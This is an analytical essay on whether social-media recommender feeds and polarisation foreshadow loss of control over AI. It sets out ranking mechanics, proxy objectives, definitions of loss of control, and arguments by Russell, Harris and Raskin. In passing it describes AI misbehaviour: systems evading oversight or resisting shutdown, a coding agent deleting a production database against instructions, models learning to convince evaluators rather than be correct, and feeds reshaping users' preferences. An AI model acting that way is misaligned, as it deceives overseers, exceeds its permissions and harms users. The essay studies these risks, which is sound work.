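# Whether social media manipulation and polarisation are precursors to loss of control over AI

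## How feeds choose posts, and what losing control of AI would mean

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X use machine-learning software, called a feed algorithm or recommender system, to choose which posts and videos each user sees. This software already steers the attention of billions of people, mostly towards whatever it predicts they will react to. Some writers on AI safety see this as a first step towards losing control of AI, while others see it as a different kind of problem. Much of the disagreement depends on how a feed works and what "losing control" means.

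### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traces how feeds came to rank posts. In the 2000s, people on Facebook or Twitter saw posts from the accounts they followed. Resharing then let posts spread well beyond their authors' own followers. During the 2010s, platforms added software that estimates what each user will react to, and TikTok built its main feed almost entirely around such estimates. Most platforms now mix these methods.

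A large platform with a ranked feed holds too many posts to assess each one whenever somebody opens the app, so a fast, rough search first cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end, based mainly on how similar users reacted to similar posts. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

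The next step turns the separate estimates into one number. The platform gives each kind of reaction a weight, multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Posts then appear roughly in order of score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, and that its model has made these estimates for two posts:

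| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.34 |

Post A would collect more than twice as many likes as post B, but B ranks first because the platform counts a reply as ten likes. With a reply weight of 3 the posts would tie, and with a lower weight A would rank first, even though the posts and the user's tastes were the same. Weights can also be negative. If the platform set a weight of −50 for reports of abuse, and the model predicted a 0.5% chance of a report for post B and no chance for post A, B's score would fall to 0.09 and A would rank first.

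Platforms usually adjust the order of posts slightly before showing them. They spread out posts by the same author and add some unfamiliar material to find out whether the user likes it. Each like, skip or pause then becomes data for later estimates, so the model learns from reactions to posts that it selected itself. People who post learn as well. Narayanan mentions US politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. He attributes much of what people blame on "the algorithm" to software and human behaviour together, and he thinks researchers are still far from explaining the feedback between them.

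### Engagement as a stand-in for something else

Engagement means the reactions that feeds predict and are designed to increase, such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time. Platform companies want advertising income, returning users and perhaps a decent public conversation, but nobody can trace these outcomes to the choice of one post for one person at one moment. Companies do get engagement data for every post, so they use engagement as a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want from the system.

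YouTube's history shows how a proxy can diverge from the goal it stands for. Until 2012 YouTube favoured videos that people were likely to click on, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. The company then switched to expected watch time, so a video abandoned after a minute counts as one minute. This was an improvement, but watch time is still a proxy, because viewers can spend as long on videos they later regret watching as on videos they enjoy. Facebook moved in 2018 to a weighted score of likes, comments and other interactions. As far as Narayanan could establish in 2023, TikTok combined likes, comments and play time, and scored videos higher when people finished them.

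The same problem arises in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists imperfect proxies among the causes of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its designers or users want. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained AI systems using people's feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

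Feeds can have these effects without modelling their users' minds. According to Narayanan, people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the software recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. These figures are from 2023, and newer models may do better. He also argues that ranking software mostly searches for patterns in behaviour, and that engineers do not write psychological tricks into it. In his view, feeds are powerful in aggregate because they are good at finding the few posts that will become popular with very large audiences, and at matching niche material to the minority who are receptive to it.

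### X's feed in 2026

X has published a detailed description of its current system. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised on 10 January 2026 to release the recommendation code within seven days and update it monthly, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The version that X (2026) released on 15 May draws candidate posts for the "For You" feed from two pools. One contains recent posts from accounts the user follows. To fill the other, a neural network converts the user's history and the posts on the platform into lists of numbers, and a search picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

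Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A ranking model estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in each of fifteen ways. Eleven suggest interest, such as liking the post, lingering over it or following its author. The other four are marking it "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, as in the invented example, with negative weights for mutes, blocks and reports. X then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network.

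X now ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Its engineers adapted the code from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released openly. A chatbot's transformer predicts the next piece of text, while X's ranking model predicts a user's reactions from a record of earlier reactions. X still ranks posts for engagement and has not put a chatbot in charge of judging which posts would be good for people. X reports that the transformer has replaced every hand-engineered feature (a signal that engineers choose and define themselves) and most rules of thumb. Separate classifiers sort posts into categories and look for spam and breaches of the rules.

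Outsiders can learn less from the published code of such a system than they once could. Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, notes that earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Musk's own posts. A preference that a model learned from data would not appear in any line of code. X's description also gives the signs of the weights but not their sizes, and in the invented example, changing the size of one weight was enough to change the winner.

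### Manipulation and affective polarisation

Critics of feeds accuse them of manipulating users and of setting them against one another. Both words need some care.

Manipulation is influence that works covertly or through a person's weaknesses, rather than through reasons the person could endorse. A gambling app manipulates customers when it times its offers for the hours when they are tired and lonely, while a doctor who explains the risks of smoking to a patient is using persuasion. Manipulation threatens autonomy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains partly as having values and motives that are really one's own.

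It is less clear whether manipulation requires intent. If it does, only people can manipulate, such as a platform's managers or a government that floods the platform with fake accounts. If it is enough for a system to get its results by exploiting people's weaknesses, a feed might manipulate its users without anyone intending it. This matters for the comparison with AI because only unintended manipulation resembles an AI system acting outside human control. When a government uses fake accounts, people are still using technology to get what they want.

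Affective polarisation is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. It differs from policy disagreement, since two camps can hold similar views on taxation and still detest each other. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party, or its supporters, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Researchers subtract each respondent's rating of the other side from the rating of their own, so a voter who gives 80 to her own party and 30 to its rival has a gap of 50 points. They then average the gaps across a sample to estimate the figure for a whole population.

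A wider gap does not by itself show more hatred. This voter's gap would grow to 60 if her rating of the rival party dropped to 20, but also if her rating of her own party rose to 90. The thermometer also does not measure whether people would refuse a compromise or excuse a broken election rule, which is closer to what matters for government. Experiments that alter people's feeds often report their effects in points on this scale.

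### Transformative AI

Fears about losing control of AI mostly concern systems far more powerful than a social media feed, such as transformative AI, which would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term is defined by the size of the effect, so it could apply to a system that doesn't think as people do, or to many modest systems working together.

Writers have used "transformative AI" for very different amounts of change, so Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed a three-level scale in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Narrowly transformative AI, the lowest level, brings practically irreversible change to one domain, such as warfare or education. Transformative AI, the middle level, changes most important aspects of life and society, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI, the highest level, brings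 change comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In writing about AI risk, the usual meaning of "transformative AI" is closest to this highest level.

Feeds arguably reach the lowest level. News publishers, advertisers and election campaigns have reorganised around them and seem unlikely to return to their earlier arrangements. Feeds are far from the top level, and anyone who draws a lesson from them about transformative AI has to explain why it should still hold there.

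### Loss of control

Loss of control, in its broadest sense, means that people can no longer correct, constrain or stop AI systems. Official definitions differ over how bad things must get before the term applies.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the assessment led by Bengio, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition changed the last condition, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The new wording includes disasters from which people could recover, but only with severe losses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to such emergencies, bases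 its classification on the difference between the costly cases and the impossible ones.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models describes loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report does, as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The fuller passage in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds possible sources of the risk, including misalignment, deception and resistance to changes of goal. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that some present-day failures already fit the European wording. One of their examples is a coding system that wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The user could not reliably direct it, but nobody had to struggle to regain control, so the case does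 not meet the Safety Report's definition.

Stix and colleagues suggest describing loss of control by degree instead. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about 1.4 billion dollars of damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance. This scale suits blackouts and pandemics better than feeds, because damage to a population's political judgement has no obvious dollar value. They also exclude the disempowerment of humanity from the study as too uncertain.

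The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them, either because the decisions are too fast or opaque to check or because people have come to trust the systems. Competition also discourages supervision, since a company that checks everything may fall behind one that does not.

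Some evidence supports the human half of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. The experiment tested one short task, which is very different from a whole society ceasing to supervise AI, but it shows that people can let errors through for minor reasons.

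Both editions of the Safety Report concentrate on active loss of control, which requires much more of the AI system than the passive kind. According to the 2026 edition, the system would need abilities such as long-term planning, evading oversight and persuasion, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. A model that scores posts has little of this, apart from some influence over what people believe. If feeds resemble loss of control at all, they are closer to the passive kind.

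Loss of control over AI could be sudden or gradual. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes sudden loss of control as a takeover by a single AI system that has rapidly become far more capable than people. The historical analogy is Chile in 1973, where the armed forces overthrew an elected government only six months after its parties had increased their share of the vote. In gradual loss of control, many smaller disruptions weaken a society until some event triggers a catastrophe, and no single system is the cause. Chin's example is an economy in which AI displaces human workers until people can no longer afford basic needs.

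Chin compares gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when one very large sell order and the automated selling that followed wiped almost a trillion dollars off US share prices in less than half an hour. The move to automated trading that made this possible had taken years. The analogy shows how dependence can build up unnoticed, but it is much less useful for understanding control that people cannot get back, because prices rebounded within the same half hour.

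Loss of control can be fast or slow, whether or not the AI system resists correction. A system might resist in small steps over many years, and people who stopped supervising one long ago might discover their mistake in a single afternoon. Arguments that start from social media mostly concern a loss that is both gradual and passive. The Safety Report's definition applies only to general-purpose AI systems, and the European code also concerns general-purpose models. A ranking model built for one job is not general-purpose, so under these definitions a feed could not itself be a case of loss of control, however badly it served its users. It could still resemble one or help cause one.

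## What would make social media a precursor

People who call social media a precursor to losing control of AI may mean any of four things. Social media could be an earlier, weaker stage of the same process. It could be a separate case that fails through the same mechanism. It could make a later loss of control more likely. Or it could be a warning sign, which is evidence of trouble ahead even if it doesn't contribute to that trouble.

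These claims need different evidence, and a finding that refutes one may not affect another. If experiments showed that feeds don't polarise anyone, it would be hard to argue that they make AI harder to govern by dividing voters. But a feed could still be a good example of software that harms its users by optimising a proxy objective.

### Early stage

Social media feeds are an early stage of losing control of AI only if they already involve the process that would end in loss of control, and something keeps that process growing. Bowel polyps are a precursor to cancer in this sense. Most never become cancerous, but doctors remove them because a polyp and the cancer that grows from it are one disease at different stages. The claim about feeds would look wrong if we lost control of AI by another route, for example through systems that write software, while feeds stayed roughly as they are now.

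Comparing a social media feed with descriptions of transformative AI helps show how much of the description fits. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected several definitions, including those of the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky and the political scientists Allan Dafoe and Michael Horowitz. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defined it by an economic threshold instead.

| Definition | What the AI must do | Do feeds meet it? |
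|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Bring about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | No |
| Dafoe | Have the potential to change welfare, wealth or power radically | Arguably, for political power |
| Horowitz | Go beyond a narrow task, but fall short of superintelligence | No |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | Replace people in at least half of economically useful work | No |

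Feeds have wide reach. YouTube estimated in 2017 that its recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing on the site, according to *Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Feeds have also influenced politics by changing what politicians post and how they campaign, which is why Dafoe's wording comes closest to including them. But the models that rank posts lack generality, and cannot draft a contract or plan a delivery route. Feeds have taken over some of the work of editors, which is a tiny part of the economy.

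A change counts on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. This can happen because people come to depend on a technology, as they do on electricity, or because the technology changes incentives, as nuclear weapons did for wars between great powers. Social media feeds would qualify through incentives, if at all. A society could manage without ranked posts, but a politician or publisher who ignored the ranking would lose out to rivals who didn't. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave racial and gender bias in AI systems off their scale because societies have made progress against such bias and can partly reverse it, so polarisation would have to be harder to reverse than that to count.

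Even an irreversible change in one domain may not lead to anything larger. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead, at least directly, to technologies with a broader effect. Steam power, by contrast, led to factories and railways and helped start the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone regard the question of which pattern AI will follow as open and neglected, and they accept that radical change could come without a milder stage first.

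The history of the software does not support the early-stage view either. X built its current ranking model by adapting code from a language model, so in that case the more general system came first. Feeds and chatbots look like two products of the same advances in machine learning, rather than earlier and later stages of one technology.

Feeds are therefore not an early stage of transformative AI in any useful sense. They do involve a mild form of passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI, because nobody checks the individual choices that a feed makes. But there is no evidence yet that this grows into something more serious, which would require showing that people who let software choose their posts become more willing to let it choose their medical treatment or their government's policies.

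### Shared mechanism

If a government judges schools on exam results, teachers may drill pupils for the exam and neglect the rest of the subject. If it judges hospitals on waiting times, managers may leave patients in ambulances so that the recorded wait starts later. A minister who knows about the failure in schools has good reason to worry about hospitals, even though the first failure doesn't cause the second or grow into it.

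Social media feeds are a precursor in this sense only if the cause of their failures is also present in advanced AI. The cause most often proposed is the proxy objective, which can diverge from what people want in either kind of system.

The claim fails if feeds go wrong for a reason other than misaligned software. Suppose a platform's managers knew a ranking rule made users miserable and kept it because it was profitable. The software would have done what its owners wanted, and the lesson would be about companies rather than misaligned AI. The claim would also be weaker if engineers could train advanced AI on objectives much closer to what people want, or could reliably notice when its objectives diverged from what people want and correct them before it did serious harm.

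Such an analogy supports only the part of an argument that both cases share. Chin, who pairs each AI risk with a historical event, compares AI-assisted biological weapons to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The attacker had expert knowledge and sophisticated laboratory equipment, so the letters are good evidence that one skilled person can do harm with a pathogen, but not that AI would give an unskilled person the same ability. Likewise, a feed that harms its users is evidence that a proxy can diverge from its purpose on a huge scale, but it doesn't establish that an AI system would hide what it was doing or resist correction, since feeds do neither.

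### Causal contributor

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his book of the same name, he defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This includes extinction, but also a collapse or a dictatorship from which people could never recover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) also counts things that reduce people's ability to respond to a catastrophe as risk factors. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* page uses the term "security factor" for something that makes a catastrophe less likely.

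Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that researchers tend to divide existential risk into separate threats, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, and to treat work on broader problems as a different kind of project. He thinks they therefore overlook causes that affect many threats at once. His main example is war between great powers. Such a war might not destroy humanity's future by itself, but governments developed the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and friction between great powers then drove the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. Ord guesses that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the next hundred years. He also considers climate change more dangerous as a risk factor than as a direct threat, because a century of quarrelling over it would leave countries less prepared for other emergencies.

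Polarisation might contribute to loss of control in a similar way, by making it harder for governments to regulate AI well. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of losing control is 5% if governments adopt sound regulation and 15% if they don't. If polarisation lowers the chance of sound regulation from 60% to 40%, it raises the overall risk from 9% to 11%.

total risk = (chance of regulation × risk with it) + (chance of no regulation × risk without it)

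without polarisation: 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 15% = 3% + 6% = 9%

with polarisation: 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 15% = 2% + 9% = 11%

The risk rises by two percentage points, which is the fall in the chance of regulation (20 points) multiplied by the difference regulation makes to the risk (10 points). The added risk would be zero if polarised legislatures passed sound AI laws as often as other legislatures do, or if regulation did not make AI any safer. If regulation cut the risk only from 15% to 13%, the same 20-point fall would add 0.4 points.

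Evidence that polarisation is dangerous does not by itself show that feeds are, because feeds are only one possible cause of polarisation. If they accounted for a quarter of the effect in the example, they would lower the chance of regulation from 60% to 55% and raise the total risk from 9% to 9.5%. An increase of half a percentage point may still be worth preventing when the harm is permanent.

Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at one in six and attributes a tenth of that, about 1.7 percentage points, to great-power war. Anyone who took the invented figures seriously, and thought of loss of control as an existential catastrophe, would be treating polarisation as a danger about as large as great-power war, and would need a lot of evidence to justify that.

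The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A little distrust between parties might make legislators examine an AI company's promises more carefully, while a lot might stop them from passing any law. The example depends on the assumption that more polarisation always means less sound regulation.

### Warning sign

A falling barometer helps predict storms, though it doesn't cause them, because air pressure falls more often before storms than before fine weather. Similarly, social media manipulation and polarisation are a warning sign of losing control over AI only if they are more likely in a world where that will happen than in one where it won't. Evidence that they are equally likely in both would defeat the claim.

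The strength of a sign depends on the ratio between its likelihood if we lose control of AI and its likelihood if we don't. Suppose someone puts the chance of losing control at 10%, so that control fails in 100 of 1,000 possible futures. If a certain kind of problem with social media feeds appears in 60% of the futures where control fails and 40% of those where it holds, the problem is 1.5 times as likely when control fails.

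| | Control fails | Control holds | Share of futures with the trouble in which control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 100 | 900 | |
| Trouble with feeds, 1.5 times as likely where control fails | 60 | 360 | 60 of 420, or about 14% |
| Trouble with feeds, equally likely in both | 40 | 360 | 40 of 400, or 10% |

Observing the trouble should raise the estimate from 10% to about 14%. If the trouble is equally likely in both kinds of future, the estimate should stay at 10%, however alarming the trouble is. People who argue that problems with social media foretell worse problems with AI often don't check whether the trouble is more likely in one kind of future than the other.

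Several signs together can justify a larger change in the estimate, but only if they are independent. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the estimate from 14% to 20%. Ten studies of the same rise in hostility between two parties count mostly as one sign. They make it more certain that the rise is real, but they don't make it a better predictor of the future of AI.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for finding early warning signs of transformative AI. The method starts with an important future event, such as a research breakthrough or the automation of many jobs. Experts list the milestones on the way to it and graph which milestones depend on which. The "canaries" are the milestones that many others depend on. They are named after the birds that warned coal miners of unsafe air, but unlike those birds, they also help to cause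 the event they warn of.

Social media appears in one of Cremer and Whittlestone's two worked examples, but as the setting of the danger rather than a precursor to it. They want to anticipate the effective use of algorithms to manipulate voters, an effect they describe as contested so far. They suggest asking people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. One plausible answer in 2021 was that automated accounts were poor at conversation, so people stopped replying once they noticed they were talking to software. Specialists in machine learning and in how language develops would then work out which advances could remove this obstacle, and those advances (sentiment analysis is one suggestion) would be the canaries. Chatbots have since become fluent enough to largely remove the obstacle.

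The other example is machines that can do the thinking required for economically relevant work as well as an average adult. Cremer and Whittlestone drew a tentative map from interviews with 25 experts and picked out three candidate canaries, including flexible memory and the ability to reason about things that cannot be directly observed. None of the three has much to do with ranking posts. The method could in principle identify social media feeds as a canary for loss of control, but someone would have to show which later steps depend on feeds.

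Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they would rather spend a little too much on watching false alarms than miss a major change. They accept that a badly chosen canary could waste money and distract people from more important problems. A low threshold makes sense for deciding what to monitor, but not for deciding how worried to be. The sign in the example might well be worth monitoring, even though there would still be an 86% chance that control holds after it appeared.

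### The test of specificity

A criterion for precursors to losing control of AI is too broad if almost any industrial society would meet it, including one that never built AI. Competing for attention is too broad a criterion for social media feeds, because newspapers printed lurid stories to sell copies long before computers existed, and television advertisers have spent decades playing on viewers' insecurities. Having goals that conflict with society's is also too broad, because it would include large corporations. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that these companies pursue profit, and that their goals can therefore often be misaligned with those of wider society.

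This is the strongest objection to the warning-sign claim. A feature that nearly every modern society shares is about equally common in futures where people lose control of AI and futures where they keep it, so observing it should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

It counts less against the claim that feeds are a contributing cause, since partisan newspapers and feeds could both make a country harder to govern. But if feeds contribute only in the way that newspapers do, their use of machine learning is irrelevant, and the argument is about media in general.

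Someone who believes in a shared mechanism can consistently accept that corporations are an older example of it, with profit as the proxy. But then the long history of corporations also counts as evidence about AI, and some of it is reassuring. Corporations have caused disasters and captured governments, but societies have also had success in restraining them through safety laws, competition law and courts that can break companies up.

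The best reply is that feeds differ from older media in the ways that make them resemble AI. A newspaper prints the same front page for every reader, and an editor can explain why a story is on it. A feed selects posts for each person and learns automatically from the reactions, so its behaviour can change without anyone choosing the change or being able to explain it. Cremer and Whittlestone make the related argument that governments and companies have always tried to sway opinion, but deep learning and the spread of social media have made such deliberate manipulation easier and more effective.

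Corporations also adapt to data, but more slowly and through employees who can object, resign or talk to a journalist. When a model chooses a post for one user, no employee has the chance to object.

Personalisation and automatic learning are not enough by themselves, however. An email spam filter may have both, and nobody regards it as a precursor to loss of control. The reply works only if these features cause the harm. The obvious comparison is with a feed that shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and learns nothing from the user's reactions. If people who use the chronological feed become just as hostile to their opponents, and regret their time on it just as much, then the learning does not cause the harm, and feeds belong in the same category as newspapers.

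Sceptics can also define a precursor too strictly. If a precursor had to make plans and resist being switched off, nothing milder than the feared outcome would qualify, and people would recognise a precursor too late for it to be useful. A reasonable criterion has to exclude the newspaper without requiring that a machine already be out of control.

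## The view that feeds were the first AI to go wrong at scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the best-known case for treating social media as an early AI failure. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that feeds learn to change people's tastes because the software can get more clicks from people whose behaviour it can predict.

### Russell's argument

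Russell starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people choose an objective and the machine finds the actions most likely to achieve it. This works in chess, where a player wants only checkmate. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the model a mistake in most other settings, because people can seldom write down everything they care about and a capable machine will pursue whatever they did write down. *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*, a post on the EA Forum, links the feed example to this difficulty, which Russell calls the "King Midas" problem after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

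In the case of feeds, the wish was for clicks. The argument has five premises and two conclusions (steps 5 and 7):

1. Feed software selects posts to win as many clicks as possible, or as much of some similar measure.
2. The posts that people see can change what they like and believe.
3. Some of these changes make people more predictable, and the software wins more clicks from predictable people.
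4. The software takes account of clicks over a long period, and can learn which posts lead to such changes.
5. Therefore the software will learn to make people more predictable.
6. People with extreme views are more predictable than moderates.
7. Therefore the software will make people's views more extreme.

The argument works even if nobody wants this outcome or has a political bias, which is a large part of its appeal. It would also explain why people on both sides move towards the political extremes.

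Premise 4 is easy to overlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate user clicks on six posts a day when the feed offers a varied mix. If the feed offers only angry posts from one party, she clicks on four a day for the first ten days, then comes to like them and clicks on nine a day.

| | Days 1–10 | Days 11–30 | Clicks over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied mix | 6 a day | 6 a day | 180 |
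| One party's angry posts | 4 a day | 9 a day | 40 + 180 = 220 |

Software that counts only today's clicks will choose the mix, which gets six clicks rather than four, but software that counts the whole month's clicks will choose the angry posts and change the user along the way. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, traces the incentive to manipulate users to this kind of long-term optimisation. X's ranking model estimates a user's reactions to individual posts, so premise 4 is open to doubt.

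Premise 6 has the least support. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, cites simulations for the claim that feeds learn to manipulate people, but only "common sense" for the claim that extreme people are more predictable. Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us* quotes an aside from Russell's book, where he finds it hard to imagine what articles a die-hard centrist would reliably click on. But a centrist may click on every video about her football club. Any strong interest makes a person predictable, and most strong interests have nothing to do with politics. Russell's testimony refers to extreme tastes as well as extreme views, which fits the argument better. On that version, the argument implies that people's interests will become narrower and more intense, and political extremism is only one possible result.

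Russell has stated the consequences with varying confidence. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among them. In the later *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism. He told the Senate that researchers could not run large-scale experiments to test the hypothesis, because social media companies were secretive and would not cooperate in good faith.

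In a 2019 *Wired* article with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, he also called for regulators to require trials of such algorithms, like those the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. According to *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), a notice from Russell's research centre, CHAI, the trials would examine an algorithm's likely effects on society before a company released it to billions of people.

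### A weak claim and a strong claim

Russell makes two claims that people often treat as one. The weaker claim is that a feed's objective poorly matches its users' interests, and the stronger is that the software learns to change its users in order to meet that objective.

Suppose a man reads celebrity gossip every night and wishes he didn't. If his feed keeps showing him gossip because he keeps clicking on it, that illustrates the weak claim. The strong claim would require more, such as a feed that, over several months, gave someone a taste for gossip he didn't have before, because gossip readers click more reliably.

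The weak claim needs only premise 1 and some evidence that clicks and users' interests diverge. YouTube's trouble with misleading thumbnails shows that they can. The strong claim also needs premises 2 to 4, and the claim about polarisation needs premise 6 as well. Evidence that people regret their time on social media therefore supports the weak claim but isn't enough to establish the strong one.

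Both claims have implications for more advanced AI, but those of the strong claim are more worrying. If only the weak claim is true, feeds show that an incomplete objective can do harm on a large scale. If the strong claim is true, they also show that a machine may treat people as part of the environment it can alter. People's satisfaction would then be poor evidence that the machine serves them well, since it might have satisfied them by changing what they want. They would also have less reason to complain or to correct it.

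In Russell's argument, feeds are a precursor only in the sense that they share a mechanism with more dangerous AI. They don't have to grow into it or help bring it about. He asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do with the same kind of objective. In a 2026 interview reported by Gardels in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says the danger begins when a system is capable enough to achieve its objectives whether or not they match ours. Feeds are nowhere near that capable, but they have the same problem of a badly chosen objective.

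The example also raises a difficulty for Russell's solution. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Feeds already learn from behaviour, but they treat clicks as the goal. Russell's proposed machine would treat a click as one piece of evidence about a goal it doesn't know, and might give the man's complaint about gossip more weight than his clicks. This would help with the weak claim but would not fully deal with the strong one, because a machine could still shape the behaviour it learns from. In *If We Succeed*, Russell warns that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and lists this among the unsolved problems.

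### "First contact"

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigned on social media before turning to AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, they describe social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI. This was "curation AI", which chose among things people had made. The second contact is with "creation AI", generative models such as GPT-3 that make new text and images. Harris says that humanity lost the first encounter, and he lists addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation and the breakdown of democracy among the results.

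Harris has since used stronger language. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that the AI behind social media was a "narrow misaligned AI that went rogue" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). In March 2026, on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, he called it a "little baby AI" that only chose which posts people saw and in what order. He said it was misaligned with young people's mental health and with the flow of reliable information that democracies need. His implied argument is that if such a simple system could do so much damage, a far more capable one could do much more.

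This sounds like Russell's argument, but Harris and Raskin attribute the harm to competition between companies and hardly discuss what the software learns. In the 2023 talk they propose three rules of technology: a new technology creates new responsibilities, a technology that confers power starts a race, and a race without coordination ends in tragedy. On this view, social media companies competed for attention, and each had to exploit people's weaknesses or lose users to a rival that did. Raskin argues that treating addiction, disinformation and poor mental health as separate problems will fail, because the race will keep producing them.

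Harris's own experience also suggests that products can come under pressure to hold people's attention without a machine that learns to manipulate them. He told Bartlett that his start-up made a tool to help readers find background information, but that the publishers who used it cared only whether it kept people on their sites for longer. He also said that friends of his founded Instagram so that people could share small moments of their lives, and that it then came under the same pressure.

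In the Bartlett interview he calls addiction, loneliness and polarisation "success cases" of maximising engagement. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI "went rogue". If the harms were successes, the software pursued the goal its builders gave it, and the fault lay in that goal, which the market rewarded them for choosing.

Two imaginary platforms show how this account differs from Russell's. The first replaces its ranking software with thousands of human editors, paid by how much attention they capture. Harris and Raskin would expect much the same harm, but Russell's argument would not apply because it is about learning software. The second, run by a charity with no competitors, sets its software to maximise clicks over a year. Russell would still expect manipulation there, because his argument does not depend on competition.

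Harris also emphasises competition when discussing AI companies. In a 2025 discussion published by the Center for Humane Technology, he said that social media companies had wanted to dominate the market for attention as well as make a profit, and that AI companies, many of them unprofitable, were racing for technological dominance. The Singju Post (2026) summarises an April 2026 interview in which he describes a "race to the bottom" in the AI industry. Raskin, in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, adds that this race could be worse than earlier ones because AI can help to build better AI, so whoever leads may pull further ahead.

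Harris and Raskin therefore also need a shared mechanism, but theirs is the race between companies. Harris calls generative AI "a totally different beast", although the phrase "first contact" might suggest an early stage of one process. In 2023 he and Raskin said the fear of AI outgrowing human intelligence was a real concern but not their subject.

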